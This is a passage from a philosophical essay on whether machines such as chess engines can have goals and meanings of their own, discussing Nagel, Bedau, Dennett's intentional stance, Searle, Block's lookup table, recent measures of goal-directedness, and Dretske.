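Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel looked for a better answer in how a system behaves when conditions change. Their theories differ in detail, but Tugby picks out two central ideas. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it makes changes that keep it on course when something within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome.

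On Ernest Nagel's account, a system directed at a goal is plastic, meaning it can reach the goal from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something gets in the way. His example was the water in a person's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water when there is too much and the muscles release it when there is too little. A chess engine is plastic because it can win from many positions, and persistent because it looks for another mate when its opponent prevents the first. The account also explains why a homing torpedo that ends up on the seabed did not have sinking as its goal. The torpedo turns when its target ship turns, but it does nothing to overcome obstacles to sinking.

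Unfortunately, the marble is plastic and persistent too, as Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out. It reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Nagel wanted to exclude it, and proposed that a goal-directed system must depend on variables that can change independently of one another. Bedau tries several versions of this condition on a pendulum, which nobody thinks has a goal either:

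| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, which depends on gravity and on the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore it | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
| The restoring forces balance the disturbing ones because of how the system is built, and not by the laws of nature alone | A marble in a bowl, since the balance disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
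| The connection between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge |

However, none of these devices has a part that measures how far the bob is displaced and controls a separate energy supply accordingly. Adding this requirement to plasticity and persistence would exclude them all but still include the thermostat. This would probably not satisfy Bedau. A pendulum could have a sensor and a motor that bring it to rest in a place where its being at rest does nobody any good. Some people would say it has a pointless goal, but Bedau would say it only behaves as if it had one.

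Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because its rolling is of no value to anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, or a builder used them to check whether a surface was steady, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. He uses "value" to mean being good for something that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant, but the water running into a whirlpool in the bath is not good for the whirlpool.

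On this view, the engine belongs to a goal-directed system because its play benefits the people who use it. But suppose a programmer had mistakenly reversed the sign of every score, so that the engine played to lose and benefited nobody. It would be odd to say that the mistake removed the engine's goal. Value seems to explain why anyone would want a system to have a certain goal, but not what the system is steering towards.

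### A mate that is not there

A user asks a chess engine to find a checkmate in five moves in a position that has none. The engine searches every line of nine half-moves, except those it can safely ignore, and reports that it found nothing. It was looking for a mate, but there was no mate for it to be related to. Likewise, a torpedo can search for a ship in a stretch of sea that contains none.

Any account that defines a system's goal by what the system achieves has trouble with an example the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave in 1963, a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but all we see is crouching, which would fit other goals just as well.

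We can't identify a system's goal just from what it would have done if the thing it sought had been there. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, and the engine would have found a mate if the position had contained one. But Scheffler noticed that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it was not waiting for cream. Such a conditional can also be false when the goal is real. Tugby imagines an owner who offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears, so that it loses interest in the mouse. An engine might also have a bug that crashes the program whenever it finds a mate, so it would never report one even though it was looking for one.

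One could add that the outcome would have followed if nothing had got in the way. But no one can list everything that might get in the way, and if "getting in the way" just means preventing the outcome, the claim becomes the trivial one that the outcome would have happened unless something stopped it. Philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define fragility by what would happen to a glass if someone struck it. Many now treat fragility as a real property that explains what would happen to the glass, and Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness the same way. The cat and the engine could then have goals they never reach, but this proposal does not settle which things have the property.

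The engine's search is a search for mate because of two easily identified parts, the test for checkmate and the large number that goes with it. Both are there whether or not the position contains a mate, and they are still there in the engine with the bug.

### A goal inside the system

The case of the missing mate suggests that a system has a goal because something inside it represents that goal and guides what it does. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers this the most promising way to defend the idea that goals are objective features of nature. He argues that a system's behavior is far from enough to determine its goal. For example, some hunting spiders seem to plan long detours that take them out of sight of their prey, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see.

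Andrew Woodfield defended a related view in 1976. He thought that our core idea of a goal is something an agent wants, and that we extend the idea to anything whose behaviour comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Margaret Boden argued in the same decade that computer programs show that this need not be mysterious, because an inner representation of a goal can direct a purely mechanical process. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, although nothing in its genes resembles a desire. One could answer that the tadpole's growth has no goal. Okasha doubts that growing into a frog, keeping warm and writing an article have much in common beyond striking people as purposeful.

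On Okasha's version, the system's representation of its goal need not be conscious. The system may compare an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, and then change its actual state. A marble has no such inner state. A thermostat has a separate part, the dial, that specifies a temperature, and turning it changes the temperature the device steers towards. A torpedo might only turn towards whichever side is louder. It would then contain nothing that specifies a ship, although its pursuit of one looks far more purposeful than anything a thermostat does. The chess engine has the best claim of the four to having a goal, because it applies its test for checkmate to positions that have not occurred and acts on the results.

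An experiment with rats suggests a further distinction, between habits and goal-directed behavior. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson lets a rat learn to press a lever for a reward, then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, he counts the pressing as a habit. A classical chess engine passes a similar test, since reversing the value it assigns to checkmate changes its next move. A network that plays without a search would fail, because changing the reward for a win would not affect its moves until someone retrained it, however much look-ahead it had learned.

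To represent something is to be about it, so anyone who explains goals by representations cannot then use goals to explain how a machine's states come to be about anything. Tugby also finds it hard to see how very simple systems could literally represent their goals. A thermostat's dial controls the temperature, but it may mean "20 degrees" only because people interpret it that way.

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, starts instead from purposeful activity, which he thinks comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever it would be rational to do. He argues that we can ascribe intentions and beliefs only because we can already recognise such activity. He denies that an explanation like "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it" must always rest on one about inner states, whereas most philosophers would say that Boris's belief that he could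 not afford it is the real explanation. If Stout is right, an engine might be purposeful before anyone had settled what its states mean. But he also holds that having an intention depends on how a person would behave in countless situations that never arise, so he too needs an account of the cat that accepts the salmon.

### Purposes from the past

Larry Wright proposed a different source of purpose in 1973. He argued that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping explains why hearts exist, and this was true before anyone studied them.

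Christopher Boorse described an awkward case in which a hose leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who notices it, so nobody mends the leak. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. A heart's "proper function" is what earlier hearts did that helped produce more hearts like them. The leak has no proper function because it is not a copy of anything. A heart that has never pumped still has pumping as its function, because it descends from hearts that did. Millikan used the same idea to explain what signals and thoughts are about.

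Not everyone thinks every function depends on history. Boorse says digging nests is a function of a sea turtle's flippers, whether or not evolution selected them for it.

A function can also differ from a goal. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with lamps show that they keep the light around them constant, but Wright said the function of this was to keep their oxygen constant. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees with the general point. The plankton steer by the light, and the benefit tends to come with keeping it constant.

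The engine with the accidental minus sign steers towards its own defeat, even though its function is still to win. Millikan allows new devices to have functions that derive from their makers' purposes. Winning may also be the engine's function in the way that pumping is the heart's, because people copy and improve the engines that win. Either way, its function depends on what people wanted in the past rather than on what anybody thinks of it today.

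### Whether nature has standards of success

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argues that functions, even the heart's, are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". Kroes (2003) explains Searle's reasons in *Screwdriver Philosophy*. When we call pumping the heart's function, we assume that survival is valuable. A function also sets a standard, so a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning, whereas causes and effects cannot fail. Searle can accept everything that biologists say about the history of hearts because, in his view, that history shows which hearts left copies but not what any heart ought to do.

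A follower of Millikan can reply that the standard comes from the history of hearts. Even if people valued noise above survival, pumping would still explain why there are hearts. Something malfunctions when it fails to do what got its ancestors copied, whether or not anyone minds. Searle could answer that this only gives the word "malfunction" a new meaning. Much of the dispute is about what "supposed to" means when we say that hearts are supposed to pump. If it means only that pumping explains why hearts exist, the claim can be true without an observer, but history is not enough to establish that pumping is a good thing, if that is what we mean.

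Bedau agrees with Searle that purpose involves value, but he does not think observers have to supply that value. Water is good for a plant even if nobody cares about the plant. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and it would be strange if they had no goals for that reason. Taking an interest in a marble also does not give it a goal. This answer depends on living things having a good of their own, so it gives little reason to think an engine has goals, since nothing is obviously good or bad for an engine.

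Kroes raises a difficulty within Searle's account. Searle accepts that a coin is not a screwdriver, although people can turn screws with it. But the coin has the right physical features for turning screws, and its users assign it that function. Kroes thinks Searle therefore needs a way to separate proper functions from accidental ones. Searle could say that the mint designed it as a coin, but then he must explain why designers count for more than users. The same question arises if someone runs a chess engine only to warm a cold room. The engine still seems to be for playing chess, and its history is one way to explain why.

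### Choosing a frame

Some researchers who build learning agents have reached a conclusion that sounds like Searle's. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices made beforehand, which they collectively call a reference frame.

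When a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description. Whether a system adapts is also open to interpretation. A trained game-playing engine adapts in the sense that it plays different moves in different positions, but in another sense it does not, because it always follows the same rule.

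The choice matters most for goals. Abel and colleagues observe that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They support the point with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher watches a system and tries to work out what reward it is maximising. A way of behaving is optimal if no other would earn more:

V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every alternative π′

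Here π is the system's way of choosing actions and V is the total reward it can expect. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero for every π, and the condition always holds. If a win, a draw and a loss at chess all had a reward of zero, a grandmaster, a beginner and a program that moved at random would all be playing perfectly. So a system's behaviour can never rule out that its reward is zero.

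But the zero reward is consistent with every move, so it doesn't predict which one an engine will make. The usual reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, predicts that a strong engine will take a forced mate and avoid a trap. Researchers therefore add a principle for choosing between rewards, such as preferring simpler explanations or assuming that a system behaves as randomly as its reward allows. Under the second principle, a system with a reward of zero should play at random, which a strong engine does not do.

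A reward of 1 for each move the engine made would fit its games perfectly, but like Putnam's matching of a rock to a program, it covers only what has already happened. Testing the engine on new positions therefore favours the hypothesis that it aims for checkmate. Abel and colleagues themselves note that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined only as long as nobody intervenes.

An answer can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary, even though critics call the choice of frame arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are true. Likewise, anyone can choose whether to count a chess engine's opening book as part of the engine, but not whether the engine finds another checkmate when the first is blocked. The comparison is limited because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to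 another, and nobody has such a rule for goals. Two people with different standards for what counts as pursuing a goal may therefore agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it has one.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one might pick the frame that best predicts or explains the system. This is close to Dennett's view of belief and desire. Choosing a frame this way would make goals depend on what is useful to an observer, unless some descriptions are more useful because of facts about the system itself.

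### What the engine has

| Account | Marble | Thermostat | Torpedo | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by error | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner representation of the goal | No | Arguably | Doubtful | Most plausibly |
| Function from history or makers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The engine does well on every account, but no account covers everything people mean when they say it wants to win. The feedback account leaves out the engine's search through positions that have not occurred. The account based on plasticity and persistence also attributes a goal to the marble, and it doesn't explain what a failed search was for. A test for checkmate inside the program explains what the search was for, but not what makes the test about checkmate. The historical account explains what the engine is for, but the engine may be steering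 toward something else.

It is reasonable to conclude that a classical engine has a goal in a modest sense, because something inside it specifies an outcome and it selects moves by whether they lead to that outcome. This is more than the marble has, and it does not depend on what anyone now thinks of the engine.

Unlike an animal, the engine got this goal from its designer. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that when a program learns chess, its designer decides beforehand how to describe the board and what a win is worth. They instead define a goal as an agent's own ranking of the experiences it might have. A rat in a maze prefers paths that lead to food when it is hungry and paths that lead to water when it is thirsty. An engine ranks a win above a draw in every game, whatever happens during play.

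## Whether real and as-if intentionality differ

Searle would class a classical chess engine's "wanting" to win with the lawn's "thirst", even if the engine has a goal in a modest sense. Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between what a system really wants and what we find it useful to describe it as wanting. He first set out this view using the example of a chess computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

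In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the laws of nature to work out what the computer's voltages will do. This is possible in principle but far too slow, and people mostly use this stance to explain breakdowns, as when they say that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player works through the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, and works out what the most rational move would be.

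Predictions from the design stance fail if the machine malfunctions. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail if the program is badly designed, but the player can make them without considering what is inside the machine. If the computer can checkmate in one move, a sensible opponent expects it to, whether it is made of silicon or is a man with a rule book.

Dennett thought that once we credit the computer with information and goals, it is a small step to call them beliefs and desires. Storing information is not enough for belief. A sheikh who owns an encyclopaedia in English but cannot read it has the information only in a weak sense, whereas the computer uses its information to choose moves. Dennett dismissed the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires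 to it, and the predictions are the same if we call the beliefs "belief-analogues".

The beliefs and goals we ascribe to a machine need not match any part of its program. In *A Cure for the Common Code*, an essay from the 1970s, Dennett recalled a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program referred to bringing the queen out early. A scoring formula that adds 0.1 for each extra legal move could easily produce this behavior, since a queen in the open has many moves.

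The engine's aim of giving checkmate is different, because the program contains a test for checkmate and a score for it. If a goal must be an internal representation of an outcome, the rival program did not have the goal of getting its queen out early. On Dennett's view, however, its preference for doing so is as good a candidate for a desire as its preference for winning.

### When a pattern is real

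Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends what he calls mild realism about beliefs, although all this can make them sound like convenient fictions. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair has a centre of gravity, which helps to explain when the chair will tip over, even though nobody will find it by cutting the chair open.

Dennett holds that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, but random errors change some of the dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take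 about 90 bits, and the description of the bars adds little. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

The same arithmetic works for chess. Picking one of 20 legal moves takes 4.3 bits. Dennett remarks that someone taking the intentional stance can usually rule out only about nine in ten legal moves. That leaves two, and picking one of them takes 1 bit. Knowing that both players are trying to win therefore saves about 3.3 bits per move, or roughly 130 bits over 40 moves.

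Searle objected in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that if as-if intentionality counts as real, everything has a mind. We could say that water tries to reach the bottom of the hill and cleverly looks for the easiest way down. Dennett can answer that this description doesn't help us predict anything, because anyone who knows a little physics already expects the water to run downhill. In *True Believers* he made the same point about a lectern. We could say it stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put.

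Dennett thought that even predictors who did not need the intentional stance would miss something without it, although the effort it saves may seem to depend on who is predicting. He imagined Martians who could predict us by calculating the path of every particle in our bodies. A chess player can move a rook with her left hand, her right hand or a mouse, and the particles move differently each time. The Martians could predict each movement, but without the idea that she wants to stop a mate, they would not see why the movements belong together.

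Dennett's 1971 account also risks a regress, because it makes a thing an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. Anyone with such a strategy has beliefs and aims. If those beliefs existed only because a second person ascribed them to the first, the second person would need a third, and so on. The 1991 account avoids this because it requires only that somebody could recognise the pattern. Two chess engines playing in an empty building would produce the same pattern as they would with an audience.

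This stops the regress, but it doesn't define "belief" for someone who lacks the idea. To take the intentional stance, we have to know what a rational agent with certain beliefs would do, so we must already understand what a belief is. Dennett can still say which things have beliefs without relying on an actual interpreter.

### Putting a number on it

Some AI researchers have turned the intentional stance into a measurement. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares describing a moving object as a device, which follows a rule that turns each input into an output, with describing it as an agent, which pursues a goal. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of description is, given how the object moved. Suppose the two start out equally likely, and a move has a probability of 0.5 if the object is an agent and 0.05 if it is a device. After that move, the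 odds are ten to one that the object is an agent. After three such moves, they are 1,000 to one.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n moves, we can write their measure as

G = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

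Here a is the move the system makes, and p_β(a) is the probability of that move for an imaginary chooser who favours moves that serve the goal. β sets how strongly the chooser favours them. We pick the β that gives the best predictions, then average over the moves the system actually makes.

Suppose there are 20 legal moves and only one gives mate:

| What the system does | Score for the goal of mate |
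|---|---|
| Always gives mate | 4.3 bits |
| Gives mate half the time, otherwise picks any other move at random | 1.2 bits |
| Picks any of the 20 moves at random | 0 bits |

A proposed goal scores zero if all the moves serve it equally well, as they do when the reward is zero everywhere.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on an agent in a small grid world. The score fell as they mixed more random steps into the agent's behaviour. The best possible strategy also scored lower when they made the goal easier to reach. This makes sense, because if 19 of the 20 moves gave mate, we would learn little about a system's goal by watching it succeed, and a system that always mated would score only 0.07 bits.

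The measure therefore captures how strongly behaviour indicates a goal, which is not quite the same as how much the system wants it. The score also depends on which goals we think to test. But once we have chosen a goal and a set of situations, the score is as objective as the temperature of a room.

### Mistakes and puppets

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objects that people are not ideally rational. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. From the intentional stance, we should suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he wants to cheat. Instead, we assume he is bad at sums. Dennett had written that no coherent intentional description is available for somebody who holds contradictory beliefs. Stich replies that there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his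 bank balance.

Dennett sometimes appealed to evolution, arguing that selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich points out that false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. At other times Dennett allowed that we start from an ideal of rationality and correct it as we learn about a particular person. Stich prefers this answer, but thinks we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal.

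Judging by chess programs, the correction seems easy to make. Anyone who knows that a certain program values a rook no more than a knight can predict some of its bad moves, and the remark about the early queen was useful because it described a weakness. So the intentional stance requires only enough regularity for attributing beliefs and desires to make prediction easier, not perfect rationality.

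Stich's other objection is harder to answer. Dennett described two robots that behave just like a woman called Mary: Ruth, whose internal processes closely match Mary's, and Sally, who produces the same behaviour by a quite different method. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. But Dennett also admitted that we would be shaken to learn that some "people" were puppets whose movements Martians controlled by radio. Stich asks why this should trouble Dennett, since the puppets would be just as predictable. We would stop regarding them as believers, and Stich concludes that our ordinary idea of belief is partly about what causes a person's behaviour.

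### A table that answers everything

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur, up to a certain length. It looks up what the other person has said so far and prints the stored reply. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it obvious that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He attributed the intelligence in its replies to the programmers who had written them.

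Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how big such a table would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A chess table would need an entry for each of some 10^47 positions, which is still far too many to store. But programmers have computed complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, and a program that uses one never misses a win in those positions.

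Suppose the full chess table existed. It would win, switch to another mate when its opponent blocked the first, and get the same score for goal-directedness as an engine that made the same moves. However, it would contain no test for checkmate and would never evaluate a position that had not occurred. A programmer can make an engine play to lose by changing a minus sign, but would have to recompute an enormous number of entries to make the table do the same. The search for winning moves would have happened when somebody made the table, and using the table would only copy out the results.

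A defender of Dennett can reply that no such table could exist, so anything that converses or plays this well must have a more complex internal structure. This makes good behaviour strong evidence of something more than lookup, but it doesn't show that having a belief is only a matter of behaving well. The reply also doesn't apply to the small endgame tables, which do exist.

Choi proposes to tell real from as-if intentionality by the size of a system's description. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and it knows if a description of fixed size can yield unlimited answers. By this standard, a short procedure for multiplication knows how to multiply and a printed table doesn't. Choi thinks this refutes Searle's claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least wherever we can specify the correct answers. But the Chinese Room already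 gives correct answers, and a short rule book is no more obviously about anything than a long one. Choi's standard also implies that a circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length doesn't know how to add, because longer numbers would require a bigger circuit.

The lookup table therefore challenges Dennett's view but gives Searle's little support. It suggests that whether a system has goals depends partly on its internal workings. But the table lacks things like a test for checkmate and a search through future positions, and an ordinary chess engine has both.

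### The coin-tester and the robot

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) also argues from his opponents' own view of machines. He returns to the American coin-tester used in Panama to accept quarter-balboas, and asks what its internal state means when it accepts its first Panamanian coin. Dennett thinks the state already means "quarter-balboa" if the owner of the local drinks franchise chose the machine because it could detect these coins. If the machine arrived by mistake, he thinks the state means nothing until somebody finds a use for it, even though the machine is internally the same in both cases.

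Philosophers such as Fodor and Searle readily say this about a coin-tester, so Dennett describes a more impressive artefact. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have built robots too, so yours has to bargain and form alliances with them. It can report on its own internal states. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

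The argument runs as follows:

1. The coin-tester's states have only derived intentionality, because their meaning depends on the purposes for which people made or chose it.
2. The robot is also an artefact that somebody made for a purpose. If this is enough to make intentionality derived, the robot's is derived too, however sophisticated it becomes.
3. Natural selection made us to preserve our genes, much as the sleeper made the robot to preserve the sleeper.
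4. So if the robot's aims are derived for this reason, ours are too.
5. When the evidence supports more than one account of what something is for, there is no deeper fact about which is right, and so no deeper fact about what its states mean.

Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived in the same way as a robot's. He says a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. In his view, if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection.

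### Whether an origin makes an aim borrowed

The origin of an aim does not settle whose aim it is. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want a chess champion in the family. They teach her the game, and she grows up wanting to win. She would not have this desire, or even exist, without her parents' plan. But the desire is hers, and it would remain hers if they changed their minds or died.

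Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, draw a similar distinction in a dispute with Andy Clark about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. People have mental images of cars only because someone invented the car, but it doesn't follow from this history that the images are about cars by convention. People can make a yellow flag mean surrender by agreeing that it does, but they can't give a group of neurons that meaning by agreement. The point about history counts against Dennett, because he argues from how our minds arose to what kind of meaning they have. The point about agreement doesn't, because he never claimed that thoughts get their meaning that way.

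If an aim's origin doesn't make it borrowed, then the robot's aims aren't borrowed just because somebody built it. This supports Dennett's larger argument that the lack of a designer gives humans no special status. Anyone who says "it only has the goals we gave it" needs to explain why the origin of goals matters for the robot but not for the daughter.

Searle objects that the robot only runs a program, not that somebody made it. The argument therefore works against people who think the robot's aims are not its own because somebody made it, but Searle can accept the comparison with natural selection and still distinguish us from the robot.

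### Whether genes can lend what they lack

Dennett saw a difficulty with his own view. Genes cannot want or mean anything, so if they are the source of our intentionality, our literal intentionality comes from intentionality that is only metaphorical. He answered that the source is the whole process of natural selection. In his view, this process has reasons for its "choices", such as the heart's pumping, but does not represent those reasons.

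Dennett supports this with the substitution test for intensional sentences. A certain enzyme corrects errors in the building of proteins. The enzyme knows nothing about errors, but selection favoured it because it removed errors, and that explanation can become false if we replace "errors" with another description of the same molecules. Dennett takes this as a sign that selection has something like appreciation. But many ordinary explanations that involve no mind also fail the test. If one lorry was both the heaviest and the reddest load on a bridge, the bridge may have collapsed because of its heaviest load but not because of its reddest.

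If natural selection has no real intentionality, ours cannot be derived from it. Selection could still have produced ours, as hydrogen and oxygen produce wet water without being wet. But our intentionality would then be original, meaning that it isn't derived from the intentionality of anything else. Dennett could reply that selection's intentionality is as real as ours and only harder to see. That is believable if having intentionality just means fitting the intentional stance, or being predictable when treated as having beliefs and goals, but then the argument relies on the view it was supposed to support.

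In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) uses an argument from biology to attack the comparison. Some philosophers hold that selection only removes organisms and so cannot explain why a survivor has the traits it does. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and only the daughter has a useful mutation. The son dies, and the daughter passes the mutation on to her own offspring. Her offspring has the trait because she had it, and would have had it even if its uncle had lived. Karen Neander and others reply that selection over many generations helps explain which traits appear, and the dispute continues.

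Nanay also argues that one thing can help explain another without the second being derived from the first. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it, but its colour isn't derived from his care. A programmer's design, by contrast, is enough by itself to explain a program's function. Selection could explain a heart's function by itself only if that heart belonged to the same type as the earlier hearts that selection favoured. Biologists can't define that type by shape, since a fish's heart differs from a crocodile's. They can't define it by descent alone, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg come from the same ancestral limb. Defining it by function would be circular, because function is what selection is meant to explain.

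This would be a problem for anyone who explains biological functions by history, not just for Dennett. Those who are sure that hearts are for pumping will suspect there is a way out of the circle. Nanay concludes only that we would have to look at how computers work to find out whether they can think.

### Whether there is a deeper fact about meaning

Suppose Jones knows about horses, and someone secretly takes him to a planet where the animals that look like horses are another species, which Dennett calls schmorses. Jones sees one and thinks, as he would put it, "there's a horse". We can ask whether he wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse. Fodor and Searle think there must be an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett thinks Jones is like the coin-tester, and that there may be nothing left to discover once we have described his history and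 surroundings.

Dennett gives a biological example. Many animals have brain cells that respond to shapes whose left and right halves match. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were buildings, the main things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. The cells might therefore signal "symmetrical pattern", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett says we can support one reading or another by asking what the cells are useful for, but that no further fact makes one of them uniquely correct.

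Fodor proposed that what a word means depends on how its causes depend on one another. A man may say "horse" when he sees a cow in bad light, but cows would not make him say it if horses didn't, whereas horses would make him say it even if cows didn't. So the word means horse, and using it for the cow is a mistake. Dennett asks how Fodor knows that the word doesn't mean "horse, or anything that looks enough like one". He thinks Fodor must either appeal to what the man's recognition of horses is for, which Fodor wants to avoid, or say that he can just tell by introspection.

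Discussing a sceptical puzzle of Wittgenstein's, Saul Kripke wrote that it would be bizarre if he had no direct access to what he means by "plus". Dennett replies that creatures produced by natural selection have no guarantee of such access. This shows that we could be wrong to feel certain that we have it, but not that we are wrong.

The examples also support less than Dennett needs. They leave open whether the cells signal a predator or a pattern, but they rule out almost everything else, such as rain. A meaning can be a little indefinite without being unreal or borrowed, just as a mountain is real although nobody can say exactly where it ends. Dennett's opponents usually believe that our thoughts have exact meanings and that these meanings are our own. If he is right about Jones, they should give up the first belief but could keep the second.

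### Standards of one's own

David Beisecker agrees with much of Dennett's approach but thinks original intentionality is worth keeping. He looks for creatures that can be right or wrong by standards that come from their own dispositions, not from a designer or natural selection. *Recipes for the Simple-Minded* describes creatures whose behaviour depends partly on inner states he calls expectations. When events violate an expectation, the creature changes it. A mouse that expects cheese behind a door and finds none stops trying the door. Its expectation was wrong by the mouse's own standard, because the mouse treated it as something to correct.

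This gives a reason to separate the coin-tester from the mouse. A coin-tester that accepts a worthless slug will accept the next one too, and only its owners treat this as an error. A classical engine falls in between. During its search it predicts the opponent's reply, and if the opponent plays something else, it searches again. But it does not change how it makes predictions, so it will make the same kind of mistake in the next game. A mouse or machine can pass Beisecker's test to a greater or lesser degree, and does not have to be conscious to do so. Searle would say that such a violated "expectation" is only another as-if state.

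### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Part of this dispute is about how to use the words "belief" and "desire". Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests postponing that question by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of something with the corresponding belief. Quasi-desires work the same way. Chalmers thinks current language models plausibly have both, and he leaves open whether they also have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

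A chess engine has a quasi-desire to win, and the program that brought its queen out early had a quasi-belief that it should. Searle could accept this as an as-if description. Dennett could accept it too, and ask what a real desire has that a quasi-desire lacks. Block's table would also have quasi-beliefs, because they are defined only by behaviour. Anyone who thinks the table lacks something an engine has, or that an engine lacks something a person has, will need to look for the difference in what happens inside them or in how they came to be that way.

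## Whether training can give a machine goals and meanings of its own

A chess engine and an enormous table of chess moves could play identically, so if only the engine has thoughts or goals, the difference must lie in their internal workings or their histories. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought history matters, particularly a history of learning. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he argued that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential to a rational agent. They had, in a phrase Dennett quotes, "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols".

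The word "access" suggests that a thinker must be able to look inward and see what its thoughts mean. Dennett objects that a state can mean something to an animal that never reflects on its states. But Dretske also had a test that doesn't involve introspection, under which a symbol's meaning belongs to a machine only if that meaning helps explain what the machine does.

If a chess engine's programmers decided that the symbol for a knight stood for a dance step, the engine would go on making the same moves. What the symbol means to them makes no difference to the running machine. A human player, by contrast, moves her queen because she believes a knight is attacking it, and without that belief she might have left it where it was. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, drew the same conclusion about arithmetic. In his view, people use computers to add, but the machines themselves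 only shift electrical impulses to which people have given numerical meanings.

### How a state can come to matter

Dretske based his account on what he called indication. One state indicates another if, under given background conditions, the second is certain to hold whenever the first occurs. Where only visitors press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his example of a neighbourhood where people start making doorbells out of nuts, so squirrels ring them and a ringing bell no longer indicates a visitor. A belief must be more than an indicator, because beliefs can be false and indication can't. If nobody is at the door, the bell didn't indicate that anybody was.

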